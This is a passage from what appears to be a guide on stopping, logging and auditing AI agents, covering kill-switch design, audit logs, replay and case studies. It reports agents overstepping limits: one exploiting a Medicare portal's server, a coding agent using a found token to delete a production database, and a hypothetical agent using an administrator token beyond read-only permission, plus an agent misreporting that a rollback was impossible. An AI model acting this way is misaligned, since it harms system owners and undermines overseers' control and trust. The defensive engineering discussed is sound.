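Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to find out whether it is pending or complete.

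### The order of a full stop

When an agent is doing harm and nobody yet knows why, the shop could stop it in this order:

1. Block new actions at the gateway and in the target systems, for the agent and all its subagents.
2. Stop issuing new tokens to the agent, then revoke the ones it has and any others it may have found.
3. Cancel its queued and scheduled jobs, and decide for each running job whether to cancel it or let it reach a safe point.
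4. Disconnect the agent's machine from the network, save its files and records, turn off automatic restarts and end the process.
5. Check in the target systems themselves that the changes have stopped.
6. Roll back or repair the finished changes.

The block comes first because it is the fastest step. In AWS's design, an operator activates a single policy that denies everything, and the gateway then refuses every tool call, typically within seconds. The team must also revoke the token, in case the agent can bypass the gateway. The team saves the files before ending the process because the evidence on a disposable machine is lost when the machine is deleted. Rollback comes last because an agent that can still act may repeat a change an engineer has just undone.

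In August 2026 guidance reported by Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says an emergency control may need to cut network access and the agent's link to the infrastructure that runs its model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another step, though its queued jobs will still run.

### Outside the agent, and closed by default

If an agent can change the setting that stops it, the stop works only if the agent leaves that setting alone. An agent trying to finish a task may treat the stop as an obstacle, as one of Anthropic's agents did with an authentication error. Britain's NCSC warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

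A switch should also fail closed, meaning that the gateway refuses every action when it can't read the stop setting. An outage of the service that stores this setting then stops every agent, but the shop can accept that as long as its engineers can still release and roll back with their own credentials.

Kill switches are easy to get wrong. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested four ways of stopping a simulated agent that makes a pretend paid call every fifth of a second and never stops on its own. In the simplest, the agent's loop checks an external flag before each call and stops if the flag is "on". Hemingway recommends failing closed, but in his sample code the agent keeps running if the flag is missing.

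The sample also keeps the flag in an environment variable. A running program normally has only the copy of these variables that it started with, so changing the flag from outside would not stop it. Hemingway wrote the code with an AI's help and presents it as an experiment. For real use, he suggests a shared database or a feature-flag service. Even then, the agent's own loop does the checking, so a subagent without the check would keep running, whereas a gateway would block both the agent and the subagent.

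### How much damage comes before the stop

The number of wrong changes an agent makes depends on its speed and on three delays:

wrong changes = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

where *r* is the number of wrong changes per minute, *t*₁ is the time to detect the problem, *t*₂ the time to decide to stop the agent, and *t*₃ the time until the stop takes effect.

Suppose the shop's agent writes two wrong prices a minute. Someone notices after 12 minutes and takes another three to decide to stop it. She revokes the agent's token, but the price database checks only the token's signature and expiry time, so the token works for another 15 minutes. The agent makes 2 × (12 + 3 + 15) = 60 wrong changes. If she could block the agent at the gateway within half a minute of deciding, it would make 31.

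The slow stop was worth fixing because it caused half the damage. But 24 of the remaining 31 wrong changes happen before anyone notices. An instant stop would prevent only one of these 31 changes, while noticing in six minutes would prevent 12. Once a stop takes effect within seconds, faster detection usually helps more than a faster stop. A rate limit also helps because it reduces the damage during all three delays. At one change every two minutes, there would be only 15 wrong prices even with the slow stop.

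The formula assumes a steady rate and counts changes without measuring their cost. A wrong price also keeps losing money until someone corrects it, even after the agent has stopped.

### The Medicare portal: 54 days to detect

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions, without the full safeguards of its public products. One question was about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its commands.

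OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for its response. It found the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had led it to review earlier runs. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

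A faster kill switch would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop and the run had presumably ended weeks before. The failed attempts at the health institute might have been a warning. A control that stopped the agent after several refused requests might have ended the run before it reached the portal.

The response was also slow. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 29 days after the incident appeared in OpenAI's records. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

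That email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If the later statement is right, the first notice gave the agency no reason to replace credentials that the model had retrieved.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to stop

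Senior staff at Knight Capital, a US stock broker, saw signs of trouble almost at once but could not stop the losses. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Before 1 August 2012, a technician at Knight missed one of eight servers when installing new order-routing software. That day, a setting used by the new software switched on an old program on the missed server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter it relied on, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

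Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. So staff spent much of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do.

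The engineers also tried to repair the system while it was still trading by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old program there too. This is a strong argument for blocking new actions before rolling anything back, because the team can block actions without knowing the cause, and a rollback depends on being right about it.

The account had a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

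### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger reduces the time to detect and decide, but only for problems that somebody described in advance.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses or interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling | Expensive loops | Cheap actions that do great harm |
| Iteration cap (a limit on steps) | Tasks that never end | Harm in the first few steps; it also cuts off long, useful tasks |
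| Loop detector | Repeated calls or messages | Loops in which the wording changes; it may also stop an agent that is checking whether a build has finished |
| Repeated refusals | Attempts to get around a limit | Harm within the agent's permissions |
| A person | Problems that no rule describes | Everything that happens before she looks |

Hemingway added a cap of 50 steps to his simulated agent, which would end its loop after about ten seconds. His other experiments tested a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for a person's approval, and a detector for repeated patterns. He wanted to prevent failures like one he retells from a developer's post, in which four research agents ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth. Every health check passed, and their owner noticed only when the bill reached $47,000. If the agents spent at a steady rate, a ceiling of $500 would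 have stopped them within three hours.

The experiments show that such controls are simple to build and can stop an agent that would otherwise run forever. Because the simulated agent does no useful work, they can't measure how often a trigger would interrupt it. The shop has to learn that from its own records. If 99% of its agents' successful runs finish within 60 steps, a cap of 60 will cut off one good run in 100, or about four a week at 400 runs a week.

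Kill switches work best when they combine automatic triggers with human judgement. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, a security executive recommends sending agents' calls through a gateway that detects unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in call volume. The gateway could pause the agent immediately, and an engineer could then decide whether to shut it down.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

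Some losses happen too fast for a kill switch to prevent. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder, Jer Crane, reported that Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so one request deleted both the database and its backups.

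Here the loss was complete before anyone could detect it. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then even a perfect kill switch would have been useless. A spending ceiling or an iteration cap would not have caught a single cheap request either. A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the loss. So would a waiting period of, say, two days before the provider erased deleted volumes, because Crane could have reversed the deletion in that time.

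The evidence comes almost entirely from Crane, and the trade press mostly repeats his post. He also published the agent's "confession", which is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim to have panicked. But he quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive saying that such a deletion should not be possible, which supports the basic story. It is less clear how much data was permanently lost. Crane wrote more than 30 hours later that he had restored a three-month-old backup, while TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) reports that the data was eventually recovered.

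### Stopping halfway through a migration

Stopping an agent within seconds may leave a task half-finished. Suppose the shop's agent is running a migration that converts stored prices from dollars to cents by multiplying each one by 100, and someone stops it after 40,000 of 100,000 products. A converted $20 price is stored as 2,000, which the old code reads as $2,000, while an unconverted one is still stored as 20, which the new code reads as 20 cents, so neither version of the shop's software works with the whole table. If the engineer restarts the migration from the beginning, it multiplies the first 40,000 prices by 100 again.

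Many databases can run a migration as a single transaction, which either finishes completely or leaves the database unchanged. But a long transaction may block customers' orders, so teams often run large migrations in batches.

The solution is to make each step idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, a migration can write 100 times the old price into a new column instead of multiplying the price in place, which would multiply it again on a second run. The old price doesn't change, so if someone stops the migration halfway, the old code still works with the old column, and the engineer can safely run the migration again later.

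Some actions, such as emailing customers, can't easily be made idempotent or undone. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a correction for a wrong email or a refund for a wrong charge. A stop that blocks everything the agent does also blocks its compensating actions, so the team should decide beforehand who will carry them out. Whoever does this, whether an engineer or a separate recovery program, needs their own credentials. They also need to know what to restore, so AWS's design records the system's state before each action.

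The team can then define a safe state, a condition the system can stay in while people work out what to do. In the safe state for the price migration, the old code is running, the old column is complete, and no batch is half finished.

Makers of industrial machines have the same problem, because cutting the power can leave a heavy part moving or drop a load. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column applies them to agents.

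| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Block all actions and revoke credentials at once |
| 1 | It stops under control, then loses power | Finish the current batch, then block and revoke |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power | Pause with valid credentials |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Similarly, a paused agent with valid credentials could resume work. If the agent is leaking passwords, the shop should cut it off immediately. If it has started a migration that is harmless in itself, a controlled stop is better. The database's own migration program should finish the batch, so that nobody has to trust the agent to do it. If this takes longer than, say, a minute, the shop should cut everything off.

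The comparison is imperfect because no single power supply drives all the systems an agent works across. A team also can't always choose how its agent stops. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes a security executive who warns that workflows could be disrupted overnight if the model they depend on suddenly became unavailable. An agent that loses its model halfway through a task stops choosing steps, but its tokens stay valid and its queued jobs continue. A team therefore needs safe states even if it never uses its own kill switch.

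### False stops

A false stop interrupts an agent that was doing nothing wrong. ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that the security company Check Point wants an immediate, automatic stop if an attacker has taken control of an agent. But Check Point considers overeager agents the far more common problem, and for those it prefers to block the dangerous action and offer a safe alternative. It warns that users will work around controls that interrupt them too readily.

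In Check Point's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without controls. These were research tests of a method the company promotes, not of a commercial product.

The shop can estimate how many false stops are worth tolerating. Suppose each false stop takes two engineers an hour, which costs $240. Suppose also that a correct automatic stop acts 12 minutes before anyone would have noticed the problem and prevents 24 wrong changes at $100 each, which saves $2,400. The trigger pays for itself if at least one stop in 11 is correct. For more doubtful signals, the shop can use a pause, which costs less because an engineer can resume the agent in a minute.

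Any engineer on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking permission, because finding someone with authority adds to the time it takes to decide. Restarting is less urgent, so the team can leave it to a named person who has seen what went wrong.

### Shutdown drills

A team can't know that a kill switch works without testing it. Tsipursky describes a suitable drill in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including some that wait in a queue, and withdraws its permission halfway through. The team then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the subagents' tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky wants this check to be independent, because a dashboard that shows no problems is not enough evidence.

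Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that shutdown drills must include agents working together. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Testing one agent at a time would not show whether another agent continues a stopped agent's work.

At the shop, a drill could also measure the delays in the damage formula. The time between the stop command and the last change in the target system shows how long a stop takes to work. If the engineer on duty doesn't know about the drill, the team learns how long she takes to notice the problem and decide what to do. The shop should repeat the drill whenever it gives an agent a new tool or a new kind of credential, because the existing switch may not cover it.

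A drill can itself cause an accident. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. After each drill, someone therefore has to remove the test data and restore the normal settings, and a second person should check both before the agents restart.

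## Logs that can be replayed

After an agent stops, someone has to work out what it did. OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach weeks later because it still had records of its earlier runs. An agent's own account can't replace these records, as Jason Lemkin found when the Replit agent wrongly told him a rollback was impossible. The software around the agent has to record events as they happen, in enough detail for an engineer to reconstruct the session.

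### Application logs, traces and audit logs

Suppose the online shop's agent rolls back the payment service. The rollback may appear in an application log, a trace and an audit log.

An application log contains messages that developers record to help them find faults, such as "error rate above limit, calling rollback". A trace follows one piece of work through several systems and shows how long each step took, for example nine seconds for the model to choose the rollback and 40 seconds for the servers to carry it out. An audit log is a protected record of who or what took which action, when and under whose authority. Its entry for the rollback would list the agent's account, the payment service, the time, the standing permission for rollbacks and the result.

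An audit log has to cover every action within its scope, and the people and agents whose actions it records must not be able to edit it. Application logs and traces can be incomplete, because developers may remove a line from a log whenever it becomes a nuisance and companies often keep only a sample of traces, perhaps one in 100. Such a sample is enough to find slow steps but will probably omit the run an auditor asks about. Application logs and traces are still useful for explaining entries in the audit log. *What Is Insufficient Logging and Visibility?*, a page from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends using both audit and application logs and correlating them across the stages of the pipeline.

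The recorder also needs protection from the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub workflow runs in the same trust domain by default, so a rogue agent can interfere with tool servers and read secrets. It could presumably alter a log file there too. The shop should therefore have its gateway write the audit log and store it where the agent's credentials don't allow changes.

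### Three meanings of "replay"

Engineers use the word "replay" for three different activities.

| Form of replay | What the engineer does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Goes through the session's events in order | What happened? |
| Re-running the software | Runs the agent's software again with the recorded answers from the model and the tools | How did the software turn those answers into actions? |
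| Asking the model again | Sends the model the recorded input and lets it produce a new answer | What does the model tend to do in this situation? |

Only re-running the software can repeat a session exactly. Reading even an accurate record doesn't run anything, and asking the model again may produce a different answer.

An agent's session can be re-run exactly because everything in its loop except the model is ordinary software. A stand-in for the model returns the first recorded answer, and the software turns it into a tool call. A stand-in for the tool checks that this call matches the recorded one, then returns the recorded result. This repeats until the session ends. No real system receives a request, so an engineer can safely replay even the deletion of a database. She needs to use the same version of the software and reproduce anything else that varied, such as the time of day, random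 numbers and the order in which parallel results arrived. If a call doesn't match, the record is incomplete or the software has changed.

A re-run can also test a new policy rule against old sessions. It can show the first call the rule would have blocked, but not what the agent would have tried next, because the agent's next recorded answer was a response to a successful call.

In *As agentic development accelerates, workflow auditability becomes a bottleneck* (2026), Brian Wald, a field technology chief at GitLab, recommends that teams make an agent's work "re-runnable with pinned inputs" and measure how often replays succeed. He also writes that an agent won't reproduce the same output if someone runs it again. These positions are compatible if the pinned inputs include the model's recorded answers. If they don't, the team is measuring how consistent the model is, and a different answer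 doesn't mean that the record is faulty.

### What ordinary pipeline logs leave out

Wald describes a financial institution whose coding agent seemed to be working well. When the institution's auditors asked about a change the agent had made to a component used by the payment service, the team couldn't answer their questions about who had approved it, what inputs and prompts the agent had used, which policy checks applied at the time, and how to reproduce the work or roll it back.

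A pipeline log shows the steps that ran and what they printed. This was roughly enough to audit a person's change, because auditors could combine the log with the edited lines and the approval. But an agent makes many of its choices before the pipeline starts, and some of them depend on text that nobody kept. A shared account can also hide which person asked for the work.

The table below extends Wald's list of what to record.

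| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Task | The full request, and the person or event that started the run |
| Instructions | The standing prompt, the project's rule files and the tool descriptions, as the model received them |
| Model and version | The exact version that answered, as well as the name in the request |
| Settings | Sampling settings, permission mode and the version of the agent's software |
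| Retrieved material | The text the agent read, because a web page or document may change later |
| Tool calls and results | The exact arguments, the tool's raw reply and the text that the model received |
| Policy decisions | Each rule or classifier that judged a call, its version and its answer, including refusals |
| Approvals | What the approver saw, what she answered and when |
| Identities | The agent's account, the requester and the run |
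| Resulting state | The commit, package version and configuration afterwards, read from the target system |

The last row matters because a tool may report success when nothing has changed, or report a timeout after the change has gone through.

Wald's evidence consists of stories about customers he doesn't name, and his company sells software for governing agents. But he offers a test that any team can use to check his claim. The team takes the last change an agent made to a dependency or an infrastructure file and tries to produce, within an hour, the task, the state of the repository, the policy checks and the name of the person responsible.

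Wald also reports the opposite failure, in which a large enterprise tried to build a common platform for all its automation before expanding its use. The work took several quarters, with debates about data formats and promises of replay that the builders couldn't keep. Product teams bypassed the platform to meet their deadlines. Wald therefore recommends starting with the riskiest changes, such as those to dependencies, infrastructure and security settings. He accepts that the repository and the pipeline often provide enough of a record for narrow, low-risk work with careful review.

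### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model draws its output at random, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test with Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The researchers asked it 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and the responses included 80 distinct versions. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight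 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab shows that rounding in a language model's calculations can vary between runs of the same request, mainly because a server handles several customers' requests together. Its software divides up the long sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so the rounding in one customer's answer depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one comes first, and every later token depends on that choice. A common explanation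 is that a graphics processor does many additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. This is mostly wrong for language models, since the lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

A changed token hardly matters in an essay about Feynman, but in an agent's output it could be the first word of a different command.

### Making a model repeat itself

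Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the server was slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, have since adopted the approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The paper argues that it suits real services badly. In one of its tests, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of the whole batch by 56%, because the other requests also had to use the slower method. It suggests that this may be why companies mostly reserve repeatable answers for debugging and verification.

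*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make answers repeatable with less overhead. Most of the fast calculations give a request the same result wherever it is in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same. The system therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of one fixed size. If the size is 32 and only five requests are active, it fills the other 27 places with dummy requests. It also replaces the few calculations that do depend on position, and ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, so it can repeat answers at temperatures above 0 too.

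In one measurement, generating the next token for a batch took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with CoRun. Zhao and colleagues got identical answers from CoRun in all their tests, but they promise this only for the same model, settings, hardware and software. A different type of processor or a new software version can change the arithmetic.

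Companies that rent a model through an API control none of these things. OpenAI's 2023 guide, *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, describes a setting that fixes the random draw and a "fingerprint" that shows when OpenAI has changed its servers. Even when the seed and fingerprint both match, OpenAI offers only a best effort at reproducing the output, and Microsoft's *reproducible output* says some variation is still "not uncommon". The setting may also be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces lacks it and another marks it as deprecated. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the October 2026 version of its API rejects any request that sets a temperature.

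A team that rents a model can't expect it to repeat an old answer exactly. But the team can store the original answer at almost no cost and use that when re-running the software.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

An auditor can query a model again only while it is available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and API requests to a retired model return an error. Judging by the dates in their names, the four Claude 4 models it retired in 2026 had lasted between 12 and 14 months. An auditor who asks in 2027 about a release from early 2026 may therefore find that nobody outside Anthropic can run the model that made it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a model, and hopes to make past models available again, but it gives no date. Amazon Bedrock and some other platforms set their own retirement dates, so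 a model may remain available longer there.

OpenAI also stops accepting requests for a model through its standard API after the shutdown date. A table quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed* gives that date as 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. A developer started the thread to ask whether a model's general name would keep working after its dated version was gone, and which version it would then point to. That uncertainty is a good reason to log the exact version, because if the log contains only the general name, nobody may be able to tell later which model answered.

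When a supplier announces that it will retire a model, a team can use the notice period to run a stored set of important tasks several times on both the old model and its replacement, and keep the results. After the shutdown, tests on the replacement show only how the replacement behaves. A team that runs an open model on its own servers can keep the weights, but it also has to keep compatible software and hardware.

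None of this affects reading the record or re-running the software, since neither needs the model.

### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder or an engineer who made a mistake may be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two texts with the same fingerprint.

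Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *H* is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. For three entries from a release of the shop's payment service, the chain looks like this:

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 14:00, the release manager approves version 5.3 | *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
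| *e*₂ | 14:02, the agent releases version 5.3 | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| *e*₃ | 14:08, the agent rolls back to version 5.2 | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

If someone later changes *e*₁ to name a different approver, anyone who recalculates *h*₁ gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the forger also replaces *h*₁, *h*₂ no longer matches, and if they then replace *h*₂, *h*₃ no longer matches.

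But the hash function is public, so a forger who can write to the whole log can recalculate all three fingerprints and leave a consistent chain. He can also delete *e*₃, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. The shop therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change. If the copy of *h*₃ doesn't match the log, someone has altered or removed an entry. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log for AWS, can similarly produce a signed file every hour that contains the fingerprints of the latest logs and refers to the previous file.

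The chain can't prove that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a faulty gateway records an approval that nobody gave, the chain preserves the false entry. The chain also can't prove that the log is complete, because an action that no one recorded leaves no gap in the fingerprints. To check for these faults, the shop needs a second record from a system that the gateway doesn't control.

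### One identifier across several systems

The agent's run leaves records in the cloud account, the Kubernetes container system and Git. Matching these records by time alone is unreliable when several agents work at once. The shop can instead give each run an identifier, such as run-7f3a, and pass it to every system that can record it.

| System | Where the identifier can go | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
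| AWS | The session name of the temporary role, which CloudTrail records with each call | By default CloudTrail omits many reads of stored data |
| Kubernetes | An annotation, or note, on the object that the agent changes | The audit log includes it only if it records the contents of requests |
| Git | A line at the end of the commit message | Whoever writes the commit can omit or forge it |
| The agent's own trace | An attribute on the trace | A sampled trace may be missing |

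The OpenTelemetry project publishes common names for the details in an agent's trace, such as the requested model, the model that answered, the tool and the individual tool call. With these names, a team can search the traces of agents from different suppliers in the same way. The conventions treat the text of prompts and answers as optional because it may be large or sensitive, so a team that relies on the defaults may lack the text it needs for a replay.

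The identifier is more trustworthy if the agent can't choose it. At the shop, the service that issues the agent's short-lived credentials should set the session name. A line in a commit message helps people find the run but is weak evidence by itself.

With a shared identifier, the shop can check its log for missing entries. If CloudTrail shows 12 changes for run-7f3a and the gateway shows 11, one change bypassed the gateway. The shop should also look for changes without an identifier, because if an agent finds and uses another token, as the one at PocketOS did, its actions would be logged under a different name.

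### One release replayed three ways

The hash chain recorded that the shop's agent released version 5.3 of the payment service at 14:02. Five minutes later, the agent requested the error rate, received "80%" and rolled back the release. No customers had complained, and the release manager wants to know why the agent rolled back.

An engineer starts by reading the record. The approval and the release are in order, and the rollback needed no approval. But the monitoring system's raw reply was "0.8", while the model received "80%". That system reports percentages, so only 0.8% of requests had failed, which is normal for the shop. If the log had contained only the text sent to the model, the engineer would have seen an 80% error rate and concluded that the rollback was sensible.

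She suspects the small program that connects the agent to the monitoring system, so she re-runs it with the recorded reply, "0.8". It produces "80%" every time, because it assumes the reply is a fraction and multiplies it by 100. After she corrects the program, it produces "0.8%". The re-run can't go further, because the model's recorded decision was a response to the wrong figure.

To find out what the model would have done with the right figure, she has to run it again on the recorded conversation. She does this 20 times with the original "80%" and 20 times with "0.8%", using stand-ins for the tools so that nothing reaches production. If the model rolls back every time in the first set and never in the second, the fault was in the program, and there is no reason to change the agent's prompt. The agent might still sometimes roll back a healthy release, because with no failures in 20 trials,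 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%.

If the supplier had already withdrawn the model, the engineer could still have found and fixed the fault, but she could not have tested how that model would respond to the correct figure.

### Storage, secrets and personal data

Storing the full text of agent runs is cheap. Suppose a run makes 50 model calls while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The software sends the whole conversation with each call, so the calls contain about 2.5 million tokens in total, or 10 megabytes. At 400 runs a week, that is about 210 gigabytes a year. If storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, the shop will be paying about $5 a month by the end of the first year. Storing each message only once would cut the volume to a twenty-fifth. Services that index logs for search can cost much more, so the shop could index only the short audit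 entries and keep the full text in ordinary storage.

Storing copies of the resulting state costs more. At 400 changes a week, saving a 50-gigabyte copy of the database for each change would add 20 terabytes a week. For most changes, it is enough to record the commit, the package's fingerprint and the values that changed. Full copies make sense only before rare, risky changes such as a migration.

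A complete record can also become the best target for anyone trying to steal secrets. If the agent reads a build log that contains a password, the password appears in the recorded tool result and in every later model call. The gateway should replace secrets with labels before it writes the record, using the same label for the same secret so that a reader can still follow the session. Filters miss passwords in unexpected formats, so it is safer to keep secrets out of the conversation and have the gateway add the credential after recording the call. A replay with labels works if the software only passes the secret along, but it will not match exactly if the software calculates a signature from the secret.

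An agent may need to read a customer's order to diagnose a fault, which can put personal data in the log. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and in some cases to erase it when a person asks. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the shop should store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. It can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. The fingerprint should also cover a random value that the shop stores and deletes with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short item such as an email address and check whether its fingerprint matches.

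A session can't be replayed once its full text is deleted, so the shop has to decide how long to keep that text. It might keep audit entries for seven years, the full text of production releases for one year and the full text of routine label changes for 30 days. It should also restrict who can read the full text and record each access, because anyone who can open every session can see everything the agents have read.

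## Justifying an agent's decision after the fact

The online shop's engineer replayed a session and learned that the agent had rolled back a healthy release because a small program had turned an error rate of 0.8% into 80%. This explains the rollback but doesn't establish whether it was justified or who should answer for it.

The cause of an action is whatever made the difference to it, which here was the faulty program. An action is justified if it was reasonable given what was known at the time, and rolling back was the right choice given the figure the agent received. Responsibility concerns who has to explain the action, repair the damage and bear the cost. The shop still has to answer to any customers who lost out, and the team that maintains the program has to fix it.

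### Four tests

Justification is easier to judge if the team splits it into four tests:

1. **Was the action authorised?** Someone entitled to do so must have permitted this action for this task. A token that happens to work isn't enough.
2. **Did the evidence support it?** Only facts available before the action count, but they include facts that the agent should have looked up.
3. **Did the required checks run?** These include tests, policy rules and approvals.
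4. **Was it reasonable to grant that authority?** This test applies to the people who set the permissions and to the risks they could have known about.

None of the tests requires knowing what went on inside the model. The mistaken rollback shows why the second test needs care. The agent's choice passes because the agent had good evidence for it, but the shop's handling of its own data fails because the monitoring system had the correct figure all along.

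Two other cases show the difference between a justified decision and a successful one. In the first, the agent releases a new version of the library that connects the payment service to the bank. The release manager has approved it, the tests pass, and the first group of customers pays without trouble. That night the bank switches to a backup server that the new version can't connect to, and nobody can pay for 40 minutes.

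In the second case, a developer asks the agent why the checkout page is slow and allows it only to read. The agent works out that the cache is too small, finds an administrator's token in an old settings file and uses it to double the cache in production. The page then loads twice as fast.

| Test | Library update that stops payments | Cache change that works |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised? | Yes, the release manager approved this version | No, the request covered only reading |
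| Supported by evidence? | Yes | Probably, since the measurements pointed to the cache |
| Required checks run? | Yes | No, nobody reviewed the change |
| Authority reasonable to grant? | Yes, if the team could roll back quickly | Nobody granted it, but somebody left the token within reach |

The library update was justified even though it caused an outage. The shop should add a test against the backup server, but one such outage is a poor reason to reduce the agent's authority. The cache change worked, but it was unjustified because the agent didn't have permission to make it. An engineer may decide to keep the larger cache, but her approval doesn't authorise the agent's action retroactively. If the shop counted the change as a success in the agent's record, it would be treating a breach of permission as a reason to grant more. Bucci and Lu similarly point out that a system can perform a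 task accurately while exceeding its authority, and can do harm while staying within badly defined authority.

Reviewers find this distinction hard to apply once they know the result. In experiments the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly. The shop can reduce this bias by giving a colleague the record up to the action and asking her to apply the tests before she learns what happened next.

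### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it is tempting to treat this text as the explanation. The argument for doing so is roughly this:

1. The model writes its reasoning before it chooses an action.
2. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the reasoning affects the choice.
3. Therefore the reasoning states why the model made that choice.

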